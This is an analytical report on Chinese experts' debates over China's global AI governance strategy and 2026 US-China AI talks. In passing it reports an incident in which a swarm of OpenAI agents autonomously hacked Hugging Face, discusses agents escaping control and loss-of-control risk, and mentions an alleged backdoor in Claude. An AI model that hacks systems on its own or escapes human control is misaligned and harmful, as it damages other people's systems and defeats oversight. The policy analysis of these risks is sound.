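# How Chinese scholars and think tanks debate China's strategy in global AI governance

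## Who are the experts, and what has Beijing already decided?

Global AI governance is the set of rules, technical standards, institutions and agreements that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. China has been vocal in it since about 2019. Chinese academics and policy institutes debate what the government's positions should mean in practice, in newspapers, journals and conference speeches, many of them accessible to foreigners. They argue over how far China should work with the United States, how much weight to give developing countries, which international bodies should write the rules, and whether the risk of an AI catastrophe should ever outweigh growth or sovereignty. Most of them work for the state, directly or indirectly, and write within limits the leadership has set.

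### Think tanks and their parent bodies

A think tank in China is usually a research institute inside a ministry, a state academy or a public university. The parent organisation typically appoints the director, supplies much of the budget and receives reports that the public does not see. In 2015 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, told think tanks to uphold Party leadership and serve official decision-making.

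Authors have more freedom than this may suggest. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe Chinese AI policymaking as highly contested and involving a variety of actors. The supervising body's influence is clearest in an article's subject and intended readers. A ministry's institute writes for the ministry and the industry it regulates. A professor can more easily address foreigners, and can attach conditions to a policy that the government announced without any.

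The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the clearest example of a ministry institute. It is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018 and manages an alliance of companies and universities, so its public output is mostly for industry: benchmarks, collections of good practice, and papers on the risks of large models. One of its test suites checks whether a model's output contains "appeals for rights" or "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* interprets this as a possible sign of concern that people could lose control of AI, but the suite also tests for violent content and breaches of "public order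 and morality".

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) works on foreign policy and security, and its main readers are officials in those fields. Foreign researchers have long identified the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, as its parent body. CICIR's public writing stays close to the leadership's vocabulary. On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to Beijing began, it published an essay naming AI as an area where China and the United States needed "constructive strategic stability", according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). At the summit, Xi Jinping and Trump adopted the phrase as the official description of their relationship. Either CICIR's writers knew this would happen or officials were already using the phrase, so an essay like this is better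 evidence of official thinking than of independent opinion.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers directly to the State Council, but it is very large and its scholars do not all say the same thing. Some write for legislators. In March 2024, when a national AI law was on the State Council's work plan, the academy released an expert draft of a "model law" on AI. The government has since given more urgent economic matters priority over the national law, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek recount. Other CASS scholars address foreign audiences. Zhao Hai, who directs a programme on international politics at a CASS institute, used the World Economic Forum in January 2026 to call for China and the United States to revive government talks on AI. The two presidents agreed to do so four months later. State-employed researchers can evidently call publicly for a step the government has not yet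 announced, at least when Beijing finds the step acceptable.

Three of the institutes belong to universities under the Ministry of Education, and two of those are at Tsinghua University. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) covers security broadly, with AI as one subject among several. It is best known abroad for its unofficial AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research on AI and hosts an annual forum for Chinese and foreign experts. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, leads it, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its honorary chair. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes both as well connected to Chinese policymakers and notes that the two Tsinghua institutes share many staff. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two institutes does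 not amount to two independent opinions.

The third is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, writes for both Chinese and American readers about rivalry and restraint between the two countries, and sets out terms on which China should and should not cooperate.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is unusual in having no ministry above it. It does work with state bodies. In March 2024, it and CAICT jointly asked companies for examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced models. Its audience is AI developers in China and safety researchers abroad, and it publishes the aisafetychina newsletter. It is a useful source but also an interested one, because it wants more cooperation on safety and chooses which Chinese experts many English-language readers see.

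### The terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, societal collapse or worse. Such a catastrophe could result from misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Chinese institutions use both ideas. The CICIR essay of May 2026 warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing co-hosted by a state-backed laboratory, Chinese and Western scientists discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control.

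The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually suggests that a system works as intended and does not hurt people, while AI security suggests hackers, spies and the defence of the state. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that when Xi uses *anquan*, the word includes national security as well as the proper functioning of the technology. In a typical example, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against 人工智能安全风险 at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). The phrase can be correctly translated as either "AI safety risks" or "AI security risks", which different departments would handle in the US government.

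Xi also paired anquan with development, telling an internet conference in 2015 that "security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security." On this view, a country does not trade one for the other. An author who wants stricter testing can cite the first half of the formula, and one who wants faster deployment can cite the second.

The Global South is a political name for developing countries as a group. China counts itself a member, although it is one of the two leading AI powers, and its experts draw different conclusions from that. Track 1 dialogues are talks between governments. Track 2 dialogues are talks between unofficial experts, such as those between CISS and Brookings, where participants can test ideas without committing anyone. The distinction is less clear on the Chinese side because most of the unofficial experts work for public institutions and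 some, like Fu Ying, are former officials.

### The official positions

Beijing set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, that states should respect one another's sovereignty, that AI must stay under human control, and that no one should form exclusive groups to hold back other countries' technology. It also calls for a larger voice for developing countries and supports discussion within the United Nations of an international body to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its thirteen points apply those principles to areas including digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and capacity building. Capacity building here means helping countries that lack computing power, skills, data or regulation to develop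 them.

The most recent statement at the top level is Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*, list its four points:

- Countries should develop AI through openness and "win-win" cooperation, and should encourage open-source technology.
- They should be more alert to risk and keep AI secure, controllable and always under human control. They should also oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI, and no country should place its own security above that of others.
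- They should encourage inclusiveness and mutual learning among civilisations.
- They should improve global governance in a spirit of solidarity, recognise the important role of the United Nations, and bring their development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together.

Under the fourth point, Xi promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. The day before, 29 countries had signed the agreement to found WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai.

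The second of the four points uses anquan in two ways. Xi asked for more caution about what AI systems may do and for less use of security as a reason to restrict trade in AI. The second request is clearly aimed at the United States. Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace American limits on high-end chips for Chinese supercomputing back to 2015 and argue that these limits gave China a practical aim in international forums, which was to escape technological constraint and isolation. Foreign Ministry documents were objecting to "exclusive blocs" by 2022, before the Initiative repeated the objection. The call for human control is older still. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should study and prevent the potential risks of AI and keep it "safe, reliable and controllable".

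On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether a dialogue between China and the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China upholds the United Nations as the main channel and is willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other means (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Guo did not say whether agreements between the two countries or UN decisions would take precedence.

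### Official talks with the United States

Xi and President Biden agreed to open government talks on AI after they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Little has happened since then, with no activity for most of two years.

- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials held the first meeting and discussed technological risks and global governance, according to the timeline in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster.
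- November 2024, Lima: Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until 2026.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Xi and Trump agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. China gave no details of its scope. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.
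- September 2026, New York: Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during the eighth round of trade talks. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted.
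- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi and Trump met for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" among the fields for cooperation.

The two governments describe these results differently, starting with what they call the technology. The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's notice of the same agreement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, and its Shenzhen report uses "super intelligence" only in remarks it attributes to Trump.

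A more substantive difference concerns weapons. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an American television channel that Xi and Trump had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, whose military commitment covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military actions, and the Chinese account by 杨 and 王 contains only the general sentence about keeping AI under human control. Until a Chinese source confirms the military commitment, it rests on an American account of a private conversation.

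The incident channel is no clearer. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV in a programme published in early October that, as far as he knew, the channel was already working. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

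It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a week before the summit Bessent still expected a session at which the two sides would share methods of testing models and create the alert channel. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions such a session. Bessent and He were both in Shenzhen, so they may have talked about AI on the sidelines of the summit. The presidents' conversation can hardly count as the planned round, since it lasted an hour and also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs, and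 the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Closed questions and open ones

Beijing does not publish a list of positions that scholars may not attack, so outsiders have to infer them from what experts with different views all leave unchallenged. This is uncertain, because experts may be silent out of either agreement or caution, but a few matters look closed. Chinese experts do not argue in public that the United Nations should lose its central place, that China should accept a technology bloc that excludes it, or that AI should be allowed to escape human control. Nor do they dispute that developing countries have a claim to the technology and to help with it, or that development and anquan belong together.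 Since May 2026, the question of whether to hold government talks with the United States has probably been closed too, because Xi has personally endorsed the talks three times.

Beijing has left open how to carry out these positions, and experts disagree about it. The experts whose views aisafetychina collected around the Beijing summit all accepted dialogue, though this partly reflects whom aisafetychina chose to include. They disagreed about what form the dialogue should take. CICIR argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to move the world towards an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned against a closed club of technological powers and wanted the Global South included from the start. Both can cite official policy, since the government supports both the UN and the bilateral dialogue and has not said which takes priority if they conflict.

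The official texts leave other questions open. They call for vigilance about risk but do not specify how likely a catastrophe is or how much growth China should give up to avoid one. They also require that AI stay under human control, without specifying whether foreigners may check that it does. WAICO now exists alongside the UN's own efforts, and the pledge in its agreement to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter does not settle how the two should divide the work. The leadership has decided to talk to the United States, but it has left scholars free to argue over how much China should expect from the talks, what it should offer, and whether a government that restricts China's access to chips can be a partner on safety.

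## Should China work with the United States on AI risk?

Most Chinese experts who publish on this question support cooperation but disagree about the conditions. Xi has personally endorsed the talks, so a state employee who rejected them in print would be contradicting him. Sceptics therefore tend to express their doubts as conditions on cooperation, attacks on American motives, or anonymous remarks reported by others. They are probably more numerous and blunter than their published work suggests.

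### The argument for cooperation

The argument has three premises:

1. Some of the most serious risks from AI cross borders.
2. Neither China nor the United States can contain those risks alone.
3. Only these two countries can bring the rest of the world along.

The most persistent advocate of cooperation with the United States is Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, who has argued for unofficial talks between the two countries since at least April 2024. Her discussion of cross-border risks in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) concentrates on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It follows the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI speeds up the search for software vulnerabilities and reduces the skill an attacker needs. It may also let a small group, or even one person,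 do biological harm that once required a state laboratory.

In an accident in July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. She thinks this is further evidence that international cooperation is important, but it is weak evidence for cooperation between governments, because the model was openly available and using it required no agreement between Beijing and Washington.

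The claim that neither country can cope alone has better support. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, an article for the state newspaper *China Daily*, argues that AI could give small groups destructive power that only states used to have, and that both countries are potential targets. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 newsletter article by a participant in Track 2 talks, explains why one country's precautions would not be enough. If Washington restricts access to its most dangerous models and Beijing does not, terrorists and criminals could get equivalent capabilities from China, or from the United States if the roles are reversed. This depends on Chinese models catching up quickly, but American estimates in the spring put them only about seven or eight months behind.

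Xiao also warns that if an AI system malfunctions and damages another country's network, the government there may mistake the malfunction for an attack and retaliate. A quick explanation from the country whose system failed could prevent this.

China can address some other risks whatever the United States does, for example by protecting children from chatbots or punishing deepfake fraud. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese participants in the Track 2 talks have argued that if Washington is so afraid of frontier models, it should start by regulating its own companies. The Americans replied that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply to AI, and that a serious accident in the United States would soon affect China too. The possibility of such an accident gives China a good reason to want American regulation, but a weaker reason to accept new obligations of its own.

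CICIR made the claim about leadership in its May essay, basing it on the two countries' capacity, resources and convening power, according to aisafetychina. The two countries do dominate the technology. Cai cites Stanford University's count of notable AI models in 2025, which credits American institutions with 59 and Chinese ones with 35. Their convening power is less certain, because countries that build no frontier models can still refuse rules that the two wrote. Cai accepts that the risks are shared and that neither country can manage them alone, but she does not think the two should decide for everyone.

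CICIR also has a different reason for wanting cooperation. *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), written by a group at its Institute of American Studies, is mainly about how two rival powers can avoid a war. It argues that relations have entered a "strategic stalemate" while the old international order breaks down, and notes that the most recent changes of order came after great wars. AI is one of the areas where it calls for more stability. Its evidence on AI is the International AI Safety Report and Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed governments in the spring. A reader who doubts that anyone will lose control of AI can still accept this argument, because talking about AI makes the relationship more stable. But a crisis over trade or Taiwan could end cooperation on that basis.

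Two other prominent experts called for cooperation early in 2026, when the government talks were still frozen. Zhao Hai called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume. Fu Ying urged the two countries at the Munich Security Conference in February to cooperate on catastrophic risks from AI, as aisafetychina reports. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, goes further than either in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He argues that AI systems with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence, and wants the two countries to assess that risk jointly.

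### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao's articles of 2026 are mostly about how to cooperate with a government that China does not trust. The earliest, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, March 2026), describes how the trust disappeared. For much of the previous decade, Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences and agreed on principles such as meaningful human control. American policy documents then began to treat AI as a core technology of national competition, and eventually as a matter of national security. Many in China came to believe that American talk of security concealed a plan to hold their country back. In Xiao's account, both sides understand the risks but still do little together as a result, because each judges every proposal by whether it would help the other.

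She also thinks the two countries have different ideas of what trust is for. Western governments tend to believe that rules and transparency can build it gradually. In Chinese diplomacy, she writes, trust is more often a precondition for cooperation, and working with a distrusted rival on sensitive technology can look more dangerous than refusing to. This is a broad generalisation about two cultures, but it matters to her argument because she recommends the opposite of what she calls the Chinese view. She proposes limited cooperation on technical risks to make miscalculation less likely, without requiring trust or trying to create it.

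Xiao bases this on the "security dilemma", an idea from the political theorist John Herz. A state that arms itself out of fear frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn, and everyone ends up less safe. Cai applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. The dilemma explains why two frightened states would gain from talking, but it is a weaker argument for talks if one of them is seeking dominance, as many Chinese critics believe the United States is.

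Some in Beijing still hold the older view. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, said in June that the two countries should deepen AI cooperation "on the basis of mutual trust", according to People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026). This is a stock phrase that Li may not have meant as a condition, but taken literally, it would delay most cooperation for years. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at CISS, told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents does not need strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. Xiao and Sun can cite Xi for some support. The CICIR essay opens with a February 2026 quotation from Xi about doing things one at a time and so accumulating mutual trust, which makes trust a product of cooperation.

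In May, just before Trump's visit, Xiao criticized the idea of an "AI race". According to aisafetychina, she argued that it hides how connected AI development in the two countries is, gives developers the wrong incentives on safety and deepens mistrust. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed working on narrow issues where the risks are clearly shared. Her other article that month, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, puts the burden of change on the United States, asking Washington for "a shift in mindset" and describing China as already open to dialogue.

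By September, Xiao was criticising both governments. In the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, she described a cycle of reprisals. The US Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots. China's national vulnerability database had reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, a scholar at a state university, also mildly criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose much of it.

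In the September article, she also now concedes that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and a better political climate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation needs no trust. She seems to think that experts can work together under almost any conditions, while officials need some protection from the wider dispute.

Xiao writes much of this for foreigners, but Chinese readers can find it too. The argument she made in May is the first chapter of *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), a collection that CISS published in Chinese in June. According to its introduction, CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. CISS therefore knows the subject well, but it also has a stake in such talks being seen as worthwhile.

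### Doubts about American motives

Chinese critics begin with the licences that the United States requires for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Many Chinese experts see this requirement as proof that Washington wants their country to fall behind. Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, research assistants at Cai's centre in Shanghai, make the case in most detail in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Around the time of the May summit, they write, Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. But under rules from January, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese buyers worry that someone could tamper with them.

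The three authors conclude that Washington has not softened and that it wants both to profit from selling chips and to keep China from catching up. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States. His remark leaves little doubt that holding China back is an aim of the policy, but the three authors still want the dialogue to go ahead.

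A second complaint is that Americans use safety as a pretext. Li Yan of CICIR argues that open attempts to block trade and research win little support, even in the United States, so some Americans present Chinese AI as a threat to national security instead. In the same People's Daily Online article, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University cites an American group that hired a marketing firm to pay social media personalities to promote American AI and warn against China's. Lu believes such campaigns are meant to bring about sanctions and protect American companies' market share. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law worries that frequent misuse of the word "security" has made it harder for countries to work together on safety standards and risk assessment.

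Anthropic gave these critics material on 14 May, when it published a paper during Trump's visit to Beijing on how tighter chip controls and other measures could preserve an American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. Tang and Hu (2026) dismissed the paper as commercial self-interest in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*. In June, their newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company should have called for dialogue. In September, Xin Qiang of Fudan University made the more general point that AI governance must not become a way to lock in existing advantages, as quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

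Anthropic does have a safety argument. As Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* explains, the company says that if Chinese models catch up, firms in both countries will rush out products with less testing and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Even if this argument is sincere, it makes the world's safety depend on China staying behind, so a Chinese reader has little reason to find it reassuring. The critics can make their case without showing that Americans are lying about the risks, because some of the Americans who worry about safety also want China to lose.

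The third objection is that Washington would write the rules and China would have to follow them. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan University authors took this as a sign that American ambitions go far beyond a safety protocol. Some Chinese analysts also doubt that an American promise would last, according to Geopolitechs. Congress or a later president could abandon the agreement, and concessions China had already made might then serve as evidence that it was hiding something or breaking the rules. The same analysts fear that American experts would gather intelligence during joint tests of Chinese models.

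The newsletter describes these doubts most fully, but it does not name the people who hold them, so readers cannot tell how many there are or how senior they are. The named critics are more moderate. Li Yan wants the two countries to deepen their exchanges on AI. Lu Chuanying contributed a chapter to the CISS collection in June. Some Chinese-language writing does put rivalry first. *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025) is an essay from Renmin University on "Sino–US strategic competition in the age of artificial intelligence". An essay about winning a competition need not reject safety talks, but it may give readers little reason to care about them.

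The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, combines calls for cooperation with complaints. In a commentary on 1 June, it called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The consultancy Trivium China, in *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), read the same commentary as setting terms for the talks.

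### Cai Cuihong's terms

Cai Cuihong has worked out the clearest set of conditions. She assumes that competition will continue and that the United States is unlikely to loosen its grip on key technologies. China, for its part, will not let Washington alone define how to assess risks or review technology. Cai then proposes three principles for cooperation between them:

- **Reciprocity.** The two countries can exchange methods for testing models, classifying risks and reporting safety incidents. China can support shared terms and compatible test formats. It cannot treat one country's test results as an international standard, or accept safety evaluation as a pretext for "intrusive audits" of a model's trained parameters, its training data or its core engineering.
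- **Boundaries.** Talks should cover dangerous matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI in nuclear command. Security should not become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent.
- **Openness.** The United Nations, international standards bodies and groups such as BRICS should have a role, and developing countries should take part in governance as well as benefit from it.

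She offers reciprocity in response to the fear of American rules, and boundaries in response to the fear that safety will become an excuse for containment. Openness protects China's standing with developing countries, some of which might resent an arrangement between the two powers. A sceptic could accept all three and still negotiate, which is probably why they are useful to Beijing.

Reciprocity is hard to apply because both sides would gain from exchanging testing methods, but they might not gain equally. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wants the two countries to share how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them share specialist knowledge in fields like biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive information. Each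 government would have to decide whether what it received was worth as much as what it gave, and after years of mutual suspicion each would probably think it had given more.

The boundaries could cause a more serious dispute, because Cai wants to protect open-source models from security restrictions. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Bessent's stated aim for the dialogue is to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. If a future Chinese model is both very dangerous and free to download, the two governments cannot pursue that aim without discussing open release. Cai leaves some room for that discussion, since she objects to security as an "all-purpose justification", not to every restriction. Some Americans would also rather avoid the subject. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate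 to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping open-source policy out of the talks.

Other Chinese experts would set different limits on cooperation. Chen Qi, who directs a centre on relations with the United States at Tsinghua, suggested in the People's Daily Online article that the two countries could begin with "non-sensitive areas" and build trust from there. This is easier to arrange than what Cai proposes, but AI in nuclear command and attacks on critical infrastructure are highly sensitive subjects. A dialogue that left them out might go smoothly for years without addressing the dangers that justified it.

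### Chips for safety

Cai's article does not mention export controls. Others have discussed a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer argues that the United States was right to refuse such a deal in 2024 and should refuse it again.

None of the named Chinese experts explicitly proposes this trade, and they differ on how closely chips and safety are connected. The Fudan University scholars connect them most closely, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This makes sense because outsiders can check whether Washington has granted a licence much more easily than whether it means what it says about safety. But the scholars do not demand that the controls end before talks begin, and they expect slow, technical negotiations about particular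 chips.

Xiao, who lists sanctions and export controls among the obstacles to cooperation, asks for less: that governments avoid imposing new ones immediately before a round of talks. Sun Chenghao would separate competition over chips, computing power and models from shared risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that escape control, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He also argued for separating issues in a Chinese-language report from the same week, ifeng's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026). There he said that the time was not right for an "AI grand bargain" and that he wanted the two countries to discuss different issues on different tracks, each on the principle of reciprocity.

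All of them treat the May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a warning. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs similarly reports that the American delegation concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation concentrated on American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese side had too many diplomats and did not engage seriously with frontier risks. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

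Chinese writers describe the Geneva talks more favorably. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls them "a cautious but meaningful step". The Fudan University paper describes the discussions as professional and constructive, and notes that a second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025. His return explains only part of the delay, because the Biden administration had about eight months after Geneva to hold another round and did not, although the two presidents did agree on human control of nuclear weapons in that time. There is no public record of the Geneva discussion, so the claim that China came to talk about chips rests on American accounts and the newsletter's unnamed sources, which agree with each other. The Chinese accounts do not contradict them.

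Beijing seems to have pressed less for relief from US chip controls in 2026. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides did not discuss the controls at the May summit, although Trump gave contradictory answers. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that relief is no longer a top priority for Beijing, which has been restricting imports of American chips to help domestic producers. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also describes less urgency on the Chinese side. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the Fudan University authors, who add that Nvidia had not delivered any of the newly approved H200s when they wrote in late May. If Beijing is no longer eager to buy such chips, an American offer to sell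 more of them would not secure much cooperation on AI safety. Beijing might place more value on the most advanced chips, which Washington still withholds.

The American debate about the trade is as divided as the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks, so that these can remain a modest exchange of technical practice. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure" on chips, which is close to what Chinese sceptics say American policy already is. Domino Theory also cites two critics of the controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant, warns that denying China technology will make technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the controls "an act of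 aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact.

Supporters of keeping AI safety talks separate from the dispute over chip controls argue that China would benefit from fewer AI-assisted cyberattacks whether or not it can buy American chips. It therefore need not demand concessions in return for cooperating against them. A Chinese critic can answer that this separation suits the United States, which gets its safety talks and keeps its controls. The United States does gain more from the current arrangement, but refusing to talk would not remove the controls, and it would leave China with less warning of an American AI accident.

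The separation works best for modest measures. Two governments can compare testing methods or exchange telephone numbers without affecting who leads in AI. Limits on releasing powerful models are harder to separate. If Washington makes its companies wait for a safety review, Chinese companies gain time to catch up, and American officials will want China to impose a similar delay, as Geopolitechs points out. Beijing would then have good reason to bring up American chip controls, because agreeing to the delay would mean giving up a chance to close the gap while those controls helped keep it open.

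The setting of the talks makes this easier. The September discussion of AI was part of trade consultations that also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Greer said at the time that chip controls were not on the agenda. But as long as Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI, either can link the two whenever it is useful.

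## What would China and the United States do together?

Under most Chinese proposals, the two governments would compare methods, agree on terms and warn each other of accidents. Only a few proposals would restrict what either country may build. The most developed proposal starts from the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

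### Building on the nuclear statement

Neither side had to concede much to make the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested two ways to build on the statement.

One proposal is to widen the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. China and the United States would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and would promote statements at the United Nations on human control of nuclear weapons and the responsible use of military AI. They might also apply the principle to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. Sun does not name these systems, and suggests that unofficial experts start defining them. Widening the principle would require only diplomacy, since both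 governments have already accepted it, but would not make it more precise. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so the main country left to persuade is Russia, where Beijing has more influence than Washington.

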